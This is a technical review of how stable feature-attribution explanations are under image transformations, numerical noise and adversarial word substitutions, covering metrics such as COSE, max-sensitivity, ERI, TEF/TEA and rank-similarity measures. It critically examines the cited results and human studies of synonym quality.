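Daroya and colleagues tested seven explainers on five image datasets and eight types of model. The models use four architectures, two of them convolutional networks and two of them transformers, the architecture behind current language models. BlurIG and Guided IG are variants of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the input. The supplement repeats the calculation with Spearman's correlation in place of SSIM:

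| Explainer | COSE with SSIM | COSE with Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 77.84% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% | 62.91% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% | 59.60% |
| LIME | 60.11% | 66.88% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 58.65% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% | 56.03% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% | 56.41% |

Grad-CAM comes first in both sets of results, but its lead grows from 1.4 points to 11, and LIME moves from fourth place to second. The results again depend partly on the choice of distance, although Daroya and colleagues call the two sets very similar.

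Grad-CAM does worse on a dataset of 200 bird species, where the classes differ in small details. Averaged over the four architectures, it scores 58.0%, against 61.4% for Integrated Gradients. Most of the drop comes from one convolutional network, ResNet50, on which Grad-CAM scores 44.0%. On the transformer ViT-B/16 it scores 64.8% and still leads. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM marks such large areas that its map barely changes when the classifier does. That is plausible, but two sparrow species may also differ only in the colour of the same patch of feathers, in which case the map should not move, and a COSE score does not show which explanation is correct.

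Every explainer scored higher on average on transformers than on convolutional networks. Whether the model's initial training had used labels made no clear difference.

### Which changes have an inverse

Flipping a map back works because a flip has an inverse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) generalizes this idea into a framework that also covers data other than images. The framework starts from a set $G$ of changes that preserve the information in the input. This set must form a group, which means that every change in $G$ has an inverse in $G$, and that making two changes in a row is equivalent to making a single change in $G$.

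One of their examples is an electrocardiogram, a recording of a heartbeat. Shifting it in time, with whatever falls off the end reappearing at the start, leaves the heartbeat the same. If the model detects an abnormal beat, the saliency map should shift along with the signal. This property is equivariance, and their score for it is

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(E,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos\big(E(f,gx),\;g\,E(f,x)\big)$$

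where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other. COSE reverses the change on the new map, whereas this score applies the change to the old one, but the comparison is essentially the same. Some explanations should not move at all. A list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction, for instance, should be the same before and after the shift. The score for this property, invariance, leaves out the $g$ in front of $E(f,x)$.

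Crabbé and van der Schaar apply these scores mainly to models whose design guarantees the same output before and after the change. This goes some way towards solving the problem of whether to blame the model or the explainer. If $f(gx)=f(x)$ for every input, and $g$ only reorders the input's entries, then differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla f(gx)=g\,\nabla f(x)$$

So the gradient map must move with the input. If another explainer's map does not, the fault lies with the explainer.

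The tests covered images, electrocardiograms, molecular graphs, three-dimensional point clouds and film reviews. Explainers that replace parts of the input with random values, such as Gradient SHAP, often failed. Integrated Gradients passes if its baseline is all zeros, because shifting a row of zeros leaves it unchanged.

The film-review result has little bearing on language models. The experiment changed only the order of the words, and the classifier was a bag-of-words model, which ignores order and so receives "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" as the same input. A model that uses word order may treat them differently.

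Explanations can also become unstable when a model is only approximately invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a convolutional network on shifted examples until shifts barely affected its predictions, but its saliency maps still did not shift closely with the input. A small ripple in the output is enough to cause this. For example, $0.001\sin(1000x)$ never moves more than 0.001 from zero, but its slope swings between −1 and 1. COSE's classifiers were also trained on altered examples, so a low consistency score may reflect ripples in the classifier that a gradient-based explainer captures correctly.

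A time shift meets the framework's requirements. Moving a recording 800 samples later, with wrap-around, puts sample 1 in place 801, and moving it 800 samples earlier restores both the recording and its explanation map. A paraphrase does not meet the requirements, first because the original can't be recovered from the paraphrase alone. "The film was tedious" and "The film was dull" could both become "I found the film a bit of a bore". Keeping a copy of the original solves this problem, but the explanation map still doesn't fit the framework, in which each change acts on the scores as an invertible matrix. The paraphrase has nine scores, one per word, and the original has four, so no matrix that turns one set into the other is invertible.

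Swapping two words throughout a text can be reversed. If every "tedious" becomes "dull" and every "dull" becomes "tedious", repeating the swap restores the text, and each score stays in its position. But few classifiers treat the two words as identical, so there is no guarantee that the model will treat both versions of the text the same way.

### Comparing maps without realigning them

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this step. It applies five changes to about 70,000 images: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, added noise, and heavy JPEG compression. It keeps only pairs in which the original and changed images have the same predicted class. Its score, FASS, averages SSIM (with the squared constants), Spearman's correlation rescaled from 0 to 1, and the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring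 entries of each map.

On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, Grad-CAM scored 0.722, Integrated Gradients 0.457, Gradient SHAP 0.429 and LIME 0.332. The score's components are more informative. Grad-CAM's broad pattern held, with a rescaled rank correlation of 0.97 (an ordinary Spearman's correlation of about 0.93), but its peaks moved, with an overlap of only 0.31 between its top entries.

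Excluding LIME, the average was 0.497 for rotations and shifts, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes destabilize explanations more than photometric ones. But they compare the two maps directly and describe no step that turns the rotated picture's map back. Without that step, an explainer that followed the object perfectly would lose points. Grad-CAM loses fewer points because its map has only 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel shift moves the object by less than one cell.

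The benchmark also reports how many pairs pass the prediction check, which is good practice and would be just as useful for paraphrases. On average, 34.5% passed for noise, 30.9% for rotation, 1.0% for compression, 0.8% for brightness and 0.1% for shifts. These rates are surprisingly low and don't fit the rest of the paper. Even the highest rates listed for the five changes average only 41%, yet the paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet across all changes, so the two sets of figures cannot cover the same conditions. The low rates are probably due in part to using models on datasets they had not been fine-tuned for. Daroya and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the altered pictures.

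### Scores based on small numerical noise

Older stability scores use a simpler kind of similar input, namely any input within a small numerical distance of the original. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, search that neighbourhood for the point at which the explanation changes most relative to the change in the input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|E(f,x)-E(f,x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

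This is a local Lipschitz estimate. A value of 5 means that, at the worst point found, the map moved five times as far as the input.

They computed it for seven explainers on handwritten digits. All seven changed considerably under tiny perturbations. LIME changed the most, even though each search was limited to 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the others. A longer search could only have made LIME look worse. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a nearly invisible change that moved the classifier's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

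Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division and keep only the largest change in the map:

$$\mathrm{SENS_{MAX}}(x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|E(f,x')-E(f,x)\|$$

They call it max-sensitivity. The name is unfortunate, because high sensitivity is good in COSE and high max-sensitivity is bad. It measures instability.

Dropping the division helps with networks that contain sharp corners. For example, the gradient explanation of $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, a common building block, is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Between $x=-0.01$ and $x=0.01$, the explanation changes by 1, so the Lipschitz ratio is 50. If both points are ten times closer to the corner, the ratio is 500. It grows without limit as the points approach zero, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.

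Both scores depend on the scale of the map, so dividing every saliency score by ten makes any explainer look ten times as stable unless the maps are normalized first. Neither score checks that the prediction stayed the same, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out. And both are perfect for a constant explanation, which Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore pair max-sensitivity with a measure of faithfulness, infidelity:

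$$\mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top E(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a sizeable random amount subtracted from the input. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drop in output that the map implies and the actual drop.

Yeh and colleagues found that modest smoothing often makes an explanation both more stable and more faithful. On handwritten digits, averaging gradients over noisy copies cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They report that both measures improved for every explainer and dataset, but this slightly overstates their results, since the plain gradient's max-sensitivity on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 was 1.15 before and after smoothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the remaining conflict between stability and faithfulness as one between fidelity to the model at a single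 input and fidelity averaged over that input's neighbourhood.

Low infidelity does not guarantee stability, either. On ImageNet, the explanation Yeh and colleagues optimized for infidelity had the best infidelity score, 0.04, but the worst max-sensitivity, 1.33.

According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model needs to know about the background noise it relied on, even if that noise changes between inputs, but someone using the model to learn about the subject matter wants only the features it uses consistently.

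### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, replace the worst case with an average. They measure the drift $\Delta$, the expected distance between an explanation and its counterpart after a small, ordinary change, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

The Explanation Reliability Index has five versions, which differ in the change they make:

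- ERI-S adds random noise to the input.
- ERI-R adds a near-copy of a feature, such as height in centimetres beside height in inches, and checks that merging the two leaves the explanation consistent.
- ERI-M compares successive versions of a model during training, or retrained copies.
- ERI-D compares average explanations on two slightly different sets of data.
- ERI-T compares explanations at neighbouring time steps in a sequence.

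The experiments used brain recordings, motion-sensor data, Norwegian electricity demand and CIFAR-10 images. On the brain recordings, Integrated Gradients had a noise drift of 0.997, which gives an ERI-S of 0.50, and a random explainer had a drift of 7.07, which gives an ERI-S of 0.12. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients had an ERI-S of 0.99. This does not mean it is twice as reliable on images, because the drift depends on the size and number of the scores in a map. Sengupta and colleagues advise against comparing drift directly between images and the other data.

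Measured by ERI-T, the random explainer drifted less over time than Integrated Gradients, SHAP or DeepLIFT (another gradient-style explainer) on all three sequence datasets. On the brain recordings, it scored 0.996, against 0.977 for Integrated Gradients. Because ERI-T ranks random explanations above all of these methods, a high score is not evidence of reliability by itself. ERI-T would have a further problem in speech, where the sound changes every few hundredths of a second and a good explanation often has to change with it.

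Other entries in the results need careful interpretation. SHAP has a drift of −0.2885 between model versions on the motion data, but a distance cannot be negative. The formula would convert this drift to an index of 1.41, above the scale's maximum of 1. MCIR, the best-performing method, has zero drift by construction.

Sengupta and colleagues tested for uninformative explanations. A constant explainer reached a perfect ERI-T of 1, but the features it selected were useless for prediction ($R^2$ of about 0). Multiplying the gradient by the input scored only 0.21 on ERI-T but selected features with an $R^2$ of 0.87. An explainer that depended only on the label scored 0.63 on ERI-T and selected features with an $R^2$ of 0.73. The researchers recommend combining the index with a check that the explanation is useful.

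### Noise in word embeddings

All these noise-based scores need inputs that can change by tiny amounts, so for text, researchers add the noise to the embeddings. The noisy embeddings usually don't correspond to any sentence, because almost all of the embedding space is empty. BERT, for example, has only about 30,000 tokens, each a point in a 768-dimensional space. Replacing each noisy vector with the nearest token usually just restores the original text.

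The score then measures how smooth the explainer is around one sentence, not whether two similar sentences receive similar explanations. Suppose "tedious" lies at 0 on a line and "dull" at 1, and the explanation is constant on either side of a jump at 0.5. With a radius of 0.02, max-sensitivity is zero at both words, though their explanations may have nothing in common. Conversely, the explanation may fluctuate wildly at points between the words that no text can reach, yet agree at the words themselves.

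The sample-based version of the Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed for discrete data, avoids this problem by searching only among real test examples that lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. They used it on about 600 records of criminal defendants. For text it would compare real sentences, but it needs a distance between sentences and a test set in which some are close together. Two independently written film reviews are rarely close enough.

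Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the same tests on an Inception image network and a BERT text model fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced each trained model's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the explanation changed, as it should. They computed the explanations with Integrated Gradients, with and without its multiplier, the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ in front of the integral.

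On images, the version with the multiplier kept a fairly high SSIM after randomization, while the version without it scored about half as high. The multiplier contains the picture, so its outlines remain after the model is randomized. On text, both versions changed almost completely, with median cosine similarities close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that embeddings have no visible outlines to preserve, and that summing the scores across each word's embedding lets positive and negative values cancel.

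They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization on text than on images, but they measured images with SSIM and text with cosine similarity. When they used Spearman's correlation on the images, it also fell close to zero as soon as they randomized the last layer, with or without the multiplier. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the choice of measure.

Their max-sensitivity results suggest caution when adding noise to embeddings. With the multiplier, the average on text was 0.330 for the trained BERT and 0.281 after they randomized nearly all of its layers. Because a network with random weights has learned nothing worth explaining, these values more plausibly suggest that max-sensitivity cannot detect whether a model has learned anything than that the explanations are more trustworthy, which is how they interpret low values. The estimates were also rough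 because they came from ten inputs with five noisy samples each. The image and text values are not comparable because the noise radius was 0.02 for both pixels and embedding coordinates, which have different units.

### Support in evaluation toolkits

Quantus is an open-source library with more than 35 metrics for evaluating explanations. Its project page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, lists the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity among eight robustness metrics. Another of the eight, called "consistency", instead measures the probability that inputs with the same explanation have the same predicted label. According to the page, the original authors have not verified the library's versions of their metrics.

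The page lists images, time series and tables as data types, with text "next up". The release notes for version 0.6.0, in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, list initial support for text classifiers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, but mention no perturbation that replaces words or paraphrases a sentence. Neither page lists audio as a data type. A recording is a time series, so a user could probably pass one in as an array and add noise to its samples. However, the library requires every explanation to have the same shape as its input, and it provides no way to align a recording that has become shorter or a sentence that has gained words.

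## Replacing single words in text classifiers

Replacing whole words always produces a text that someone could type, unlike adding noise to embeddings. Ivankay and colleagues replaced words in TextExplanationFooler (TEF), the search that found the horror-film and Rumsfeld examples. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA).

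Each search can be read as a definition of similar texts. Two texts are similar if the classifier gives them the same label and one can be turned into the other by replacing a limited share of its words, each with a word from a short list of candidates. *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) points out that one-for-one replacement maps each new word to the word it replaced, so this definition also determines the alignment.

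### How TextExplanationFooler searches

TEF looks for the similar text whose saliency map is furthest from the original map:

$$\max_{\tilde x\in N(x)} D\big(E(f,\tilde x),\,E(f,x)\big)$$

Here $N(x)$ is the set of similar texts and $D$ is their Pearson-based distance. The search only needs the classifier's outputs and the explainer's maps. It works as follows:

1. Blank out each word in turn by setting its embedding to zero, and measure how far the map moves. The words that move it most come first in the queue.
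2. Take the first word in the queue, unless it is a function word such as "the", and look up its 15 nearest neighbours in a table of synonym embeddings.
3. Drop the neighbours that are a different part of speech.
4. Try each remaining neighbour in the text. Drop it if the label changes. Of the rest, keep the one that moves the map furthest from the original, provided it beats the distance reached so far.
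5. Leave that replacement in place and go on to the next word, until the share of replaced words reaches a limit. The experiments went up to 40%.

This shortcut is necessary because the neighbourhood is too large to search in full. In a 45-word news item, a 40% limit allows 18 replacements, and 15 candidates for each of 18 chosen words already give about $10^{21}$ texts. TEF computes at most 720 maps of altered texts, 45 for the ranking and 15 for each of the 45 words, so the true maximum may be larger than the one it finds. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) aims to prove that no combination of listed synonyms changes the classifier's label. A similar proof for explanations would need an upper limit on $D$.

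Ivankay and colleagues ran TEF on news topics, short and long film reviews, Yelp ratings and fake-news articles. They trained six kinds of classifier, three older networks and three transformers from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). The explainers were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights, which record how strongly a model draws on each token while processing the others.

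On every dataset, model and explainer, TEF lowered the correlation between the two maps more than random synonyms did. With the two gradient-based explainers, no architecture was clearly more robust than the others. Transformers' attention weights were more robust than the other explanations, although in BERT the later layers were more fragile than the earlier ones.

Two further experiments show that most of TEF's effect comes from trying many substitutes and keeping the most damaging one. Shuffling the queue of words but still choosing the most damaging candidate made TEF only slightly worse. Keeping the queue but choosing candidates at random left it barely better than a fully random search.

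The replacements also worked on models and explainers that the search had never queried. With about a tenth of the words replaced, some of these transferred edits lowered the correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random synonyms did. Ivankay and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations are fragile in general. The same drop would also occur if the edits had changed the meaning of the texts, because every faithful explainer should then change its explanation.

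### Dividing by the size of the edit

TEF gives no credit for a subtle edit. A replacement that turns the text into nonsense counts as much as one that a reader would overlook, provided the map moves equally far. With TEA, Ivankay and colleagues introduced a robustness constant that divides the change in the map by the perceptibility of the edit:

$$k(x)=\max_{\tilde x\in N(x)}\frac{D\big(E(f,\tilde x),\,E(f,x)\big)}{d_s(\tilde x,x)}$$

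They average $k$ over a dataset, and a high value means a fragile explanation. The formula resembles the local Lipschitz estimate, but $d_s$ is a distance between texts. In one version, the distance comes from a sentence encoder (a network that turns a sentence into a single vector) and is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Another version uses the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model.

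One example is a complete film review, "press the delete key". TEA replaces "press" with "hit", and TEF replaces it with "newspaper", presumably because the part-of-speech tagger misclassified "press" as a noun. The label stays Negative both times.

| Replacement for "press" | Pearson's correlation | Distance between maps | Sentence similarity | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hit | −0.05 | 0.525 | 0.98 | 30 |
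| newspaper | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.1 |

The constant $k$ ranks these two edits sensibly, but most of the difference in $k$ comes from the sentence encoder, not the explainer. The distance between maps is only 2.6 times as large for "hit", while the size of the edit (one minus the similarity) is a tenth as large. When the similarity is close to 1, $k$ is also very sensitive to the encoder. A similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.98 would double it. The perplexity version has another problem. An edit can make a text more fluent, which makes the denominator zero or negative.

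The search does not maximize $k$ either. As printed, TEA's algorithm accepts any replacement that increases the distance between the maps, regardless of the size of the edit. Suppose one replacement gives a map distance of 0.3 for an edit of size 0.01, so $k$ is 30. If a second replacement raises the distance to 0.5 and the edit size to 0.05, the search accepts it, and $k$ falls to 10.

TEA also finds substitutes differently, by hiding the word and using DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict what could fill the gap. To save time, it hides up to 15% of the words at once. The algorithm excludes function words, but it doesn't check that a candidate is a synonym or even the same part of speech.

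Ivankay and colleagues compared the two searches, TEA and TEF, over the whole range of replacement limits. For most combinations of model and explainer, TEA's total $k$ was 30 to 50% higher than TEF's when a sentence encoder measured the edit, and 50 to 150% higher when perplexity was used. They conclude that TEA estimates robustness more tightly, which holds only if its edits are as small as these two measures indicate.

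*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes other ratio scores that divide by the change in the model's internal representations or logits, which avoids comparing the texts. Dividing by the change in logits would account for an edit that doesn't change the label but sharply lowers the classifier's confidence.

### Where the synonyms come from

Word embeddings place words that appear in similar contexts close together, including antonyms such as "good" and "bad". TEF therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted after training to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. This mostly solves the antonym problem, but near neighbours still aren't always synonyms. TEF's most frequent replacements included "tar" for "oil", "cine" for "film" and "goldman" for "reuters".

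Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined lists of 30 candidates for words in news items. They compared the candidates with WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. The table shows how many of the 30 fell into each category on average:

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | Anything else |
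|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The "anything else" group may include some reasonable replacements that WordNet omits, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate that group. Still, hiding the word, as TEA does, produced the fewest synonyms of the three methods. The text "the film was" followed by a gap gives a language model no information about whether the missing word was praise.

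Replacements looked up in WordNet itself can still have the wrong meaning, because most words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" could become "commend", but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to another sense. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements made by an attack that uses WordNet this way. They found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense of that word.

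### A near-synonym that turns a complaint into praise

In long film reviews, TEF most often replaced "bad" with "wicked". The two words are neighbours because both can mean "evil". But "a bad comedy" is a criticism, while "a wicked comedy" is normally a compliment, meaning that the jokes are sharp and mischievous. Both words are adjectives, so the replacement passes the part-of-speech filter and would also pass a grammar checker.

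If the classifier recognises the compliment, the label changes to Positive and TEF discards the edit. Otherwise, the label stays Negative, and TEF keeps the edit and counts any change in the map as evidence of an unstable explanation. Requiring an unchanged label therefore excludes only the changes in meaning that the classifier detects. When the classifier misses one, a low consistency score may reflect its failure to change the label.

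This matters even more when researchers use such edits to repair a model. *DARE* (2023) reports that training medical text classifiers against word replacements makes their explanations considerably more robust. If the replacements include pairs like "bad" and "wicked", the training also teaches the classifier to ignore a real difference in meaning.

### Similarity thresholds and grammar checks

Many searches require a minimum similarity between the original and edited sentences. Chiang and Lee tested this requirement by replacing one to ten words in news items and measuring similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Ivankay and colleagues also use. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as true synonyms did. Replacing ten words with random common ones still left it at roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower.

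Ivankay and colleagues report that the encoder's similarity scores for TEF's edits mostly stayed above 0.7. This is little evidence that the edits preserved the meaning, because replacing a word with its antonym may barely change the encoder's output. The problem is worse for $k$, which has the encoder's similarity in its denominator. When that happens, the edit looks tiny and the explanation looks extremely fragile.

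A similarity threshold for individual words works better in some cases. With counter-fitted embeddings, it separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly. It is much worse at separating the right sense of a word from the wrong one, and it favours other forms of the same word, such as "compares" for "compare", over synonyms.

Those forms are usually ungrammatical, and grammar checkers miss many of them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into a wrong form, the open-source checker LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors per sentence. TEA's evaluation uses LanguageTool to count the errors that an edit introduces, so its counts are probably too low.

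### What human readers think

Human studies of word replacement have mostly looked at attacks that try to change the label, not the explanation. TextFooler, one of the best known, uses the same counter-fitted embeddings as TEF. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

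People rated how far they agreed that TextFooler's changes preserved the text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, close to "not sure". With the minimum similarity raised to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and a grammar check added, ratings rose to about 4 ("agree"). The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Most of those classifiers' apparent weakness therefore depended on poor replacements. The same experiment would be easy to run on explanations, since TEF as described has neither threshold.

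Two later studies compared several attacks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people whether single replacements in a short stretch of text preserved the meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people whether whole edited reviews were positive or negative.

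| Attack | Source of substitutes | Replacements rated better than "somewhat agree" (Hauser and colleagues) | Reviews given the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | Language model | 3% | 55.4% |
| Unedited reviews | – | – | 88.8% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, and the attacks that use a language model do worst. With two classes, 55.4% is not much better than guessing.

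Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete attacks preserve meaning. If 24% of replacements are acceptable and an attack makes three, the chance that all three are acceptable is $0.24^3$, or 1.4%. Weighting this calculation by the number of replacements per attack, they concluded that 96 to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. The estimate assumes that replacements are independent and that one doubtful word makes the whole text fail.

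In TextFooler's row, most replacements fail the test of meaning, but readers label the edited reviews almost as accurately as the unedited ones because the rest of the review still conveys the verdict. A consistency metric therefore needs replacements that preserve meaning as well as the label. If "riveting" becomes "baffling" in a review that remains positive overall, the saliency map should change.

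These percentages do not transfer directly to TEF and TEA. An attack on the label succeeds whenever the predicted label flips, so its successes include replacements that reverse the meaning. TEF and TEA discard such replacements if they change the classifier's prediction, so their edits probably preserve the correct label more often. But they also select the replacements that change the map most, and changing the meaning is one way to do that.

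### Worst cases and averages

TEF and TEA report the result for the worst text they can find, whereas COSE averages over changes chosen without regard to their effect. The two kinds of score can differ greatly for the same explainer. For example, if a word has 15 possible substitutes, of which 14 move the map by 0.05 and one moves it by 0.5, the worst case is 0.5 and the average is 0.08.

If one valid edit overturns an explanation, an auditor cannot rely on that explanation when someone has a motive to choose the wording. This worst case does not show how often ordinary users would encounter the problem. The worst-case score also rises as the search tries more candidates, even if the explainer stays the same, so two scores are comparable only if their searches had the same candidates and limits.

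An average can support a claim about how often something happens, but only for the kinds of edit sampled, and it can completely hide a rare failure. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) explain many noisy copies of an input and test whether each feature's median score is above a chosen threshold. For example, if a word's true median is no higher than the threshold, the word has at most a 1.1% chance of scoring above it in nine or more of ten copies. Their tests included text as well as images.

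Selecting vulnerable examples can also make the edits worse. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), human judges found that replacing a word with a synonym preserved the sentiment of 85% of ordinary examples but only 71% of the examples that a search had picked out as vulnerable.

One remedy is to pair every selected edit with a random one. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does this for large language models by replacing the same token once with a harmful choice and once with a random one. It measures the effect on outputs and internal representations, but the design would suit explanations equally well. With random synonyms as the control, the difference between the two effects would show how much of the change in the explanation comes from the search.

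### Ordinary edits on larger language models

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the average-case approach with BERT, RoBERTa and the 2024 language model families Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. Their explainer deletes each word in turn and records the drop in the model's confidence. They made 64,800 comparisons between original and altered versions of news items and film reviews. The alterations were typing errors, deleted or shuffled words, WordNet synonyms, and translation into German and back. The flip rate measures how often the most important word changes between the two versions.

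The average flip rate was 0.470 for BERT and RoBERTa and 0.125 for the larger models. The largest model, Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had a rate of 0.083. Synonyms and back-translation hardly affected either group. The rates were 0.027 to 0.030 for BERT and RoBERTa and 0.021 to 0.022 for the larger models. Ordinary synonyms changed the top word in about three texts out of a hundred, even in BERT, whose explanations TEF can alter drastically.

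That figure is probably too low. The number of replaced words is 5, 10 or 20% of the text, rounded down, so at 5% a sentence of fewer than 20 words does not change. Many of the short film reviews must therefore have been compared with identical copies.

The advantage of the larger models may also be partly an artefact of how ties are broken. If a model is so confident that deleting any single word makes no difference, every word scores zero. Zhang and colleagues break ties by choosing the leftmost word, so that word would be the top word in both versions and the pair would count as stable. The gap remained when they repeated the comparison with only the pairs whose label had stayed the same, but this does not rule out ties as a cause. Counting the tied texts would show whether ties could explain the gap.

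RoBERTa's results are also odd because its rate of label changes was zero to three decimal places on every dataset, even though some edits deleted a fifth of the words. A classifier that gave every text the same label would produce the same result, and the paper does not report the models' accuracies, which could help rule this out.

The high rates for deleted words, 0.834 for the older models, should be read with similar caution. The printed formula compares the positions of the top words, so deleting an earlier word can count as a flip even when the same word still ranks highest. Synonym replacement avoids this problem because every word keeps its position.

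A worst-case search on these models would require a lot of computation with this explainer. Explaining a 45-word text takes 46 model calls, so the 720 maps that TEF may need would take about 33,000 calls for a single news item.

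## Comparing ranked lists of words

An attack on a classifier ends when the label flips, but no similar event shows that an explanation has changed enough, so the researcher has to choose a saliency distance and a cut-off. Burger, Walter and Le (2024) examined how much this choice affects whether LIME looks stable on text in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*.

One of their examples is a short text by someone who loves dogs but wishes for more help while playing tennis. The search replaced "play" with "toy", and LIME's ranking changed as follows:

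| Rank | Original text | Score | Edited text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dogs | 2.60 | tennis | 3.04 |
| 2 | balls | 2.10 | dogs | 2.68 |
| 3 | helpful | 0.44 | balls | 2.22 |
| 4 | fetching | 0.39 | love | 0.47 |
| 5 | love | 0.29 | fetching | 0.42 |
| 6 | play | 0.07 | toy | 0.39 |
| 7 | tennis | 0.04 | helpful | 0.39 |
| 8 | wish | 0.03 | wish | 0.09 |

### Four measures on one pair of lists

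The Jaccard index divides the number of words that appear in both lists by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined, and it ignores the order of the words.

Kendall's distance counts the pairs of words that are in opposite order in the two lists. Dividing this count by the total number of pairs and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. In the example, "tennis" moves above five of the other shared words, "helpful" drops below two, and "love" moves above "fetching", so 8 of the 21 pairs are inverted.

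Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved between two lists. For lists of $n$ words, the total cannot exceed $n^2/2$, which is 32 here. A word missing from the second list has no new place, so Burger and colleagues suggest a penalty of $n/2$. The shared words move 14 places in total, and the missing word "play" adds 4.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which are often incomplete and share only some of their entries. If $X_i$ is the number of words that the first $i$ places of both lists have in common, and $d$ is the length of the lists, then

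$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{X_d}{d}\,p^d+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{X_i}{i}\,p^i$$

The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value puts most of the weight on the first few places. In the example, the overlaps $X_i/i$ are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 2/4, 4/5, 4/6, 6/7 and 7/8.

| Measure | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 7/9 | 0.78 |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | | 0.69 |
| Kendall | 1 − 8/21 | 0.62 |
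| RBO, $p=0.7$ | | 0.45 |
| Footrule | 1 − 18/32 | 0.44 |
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | | 0.29 |

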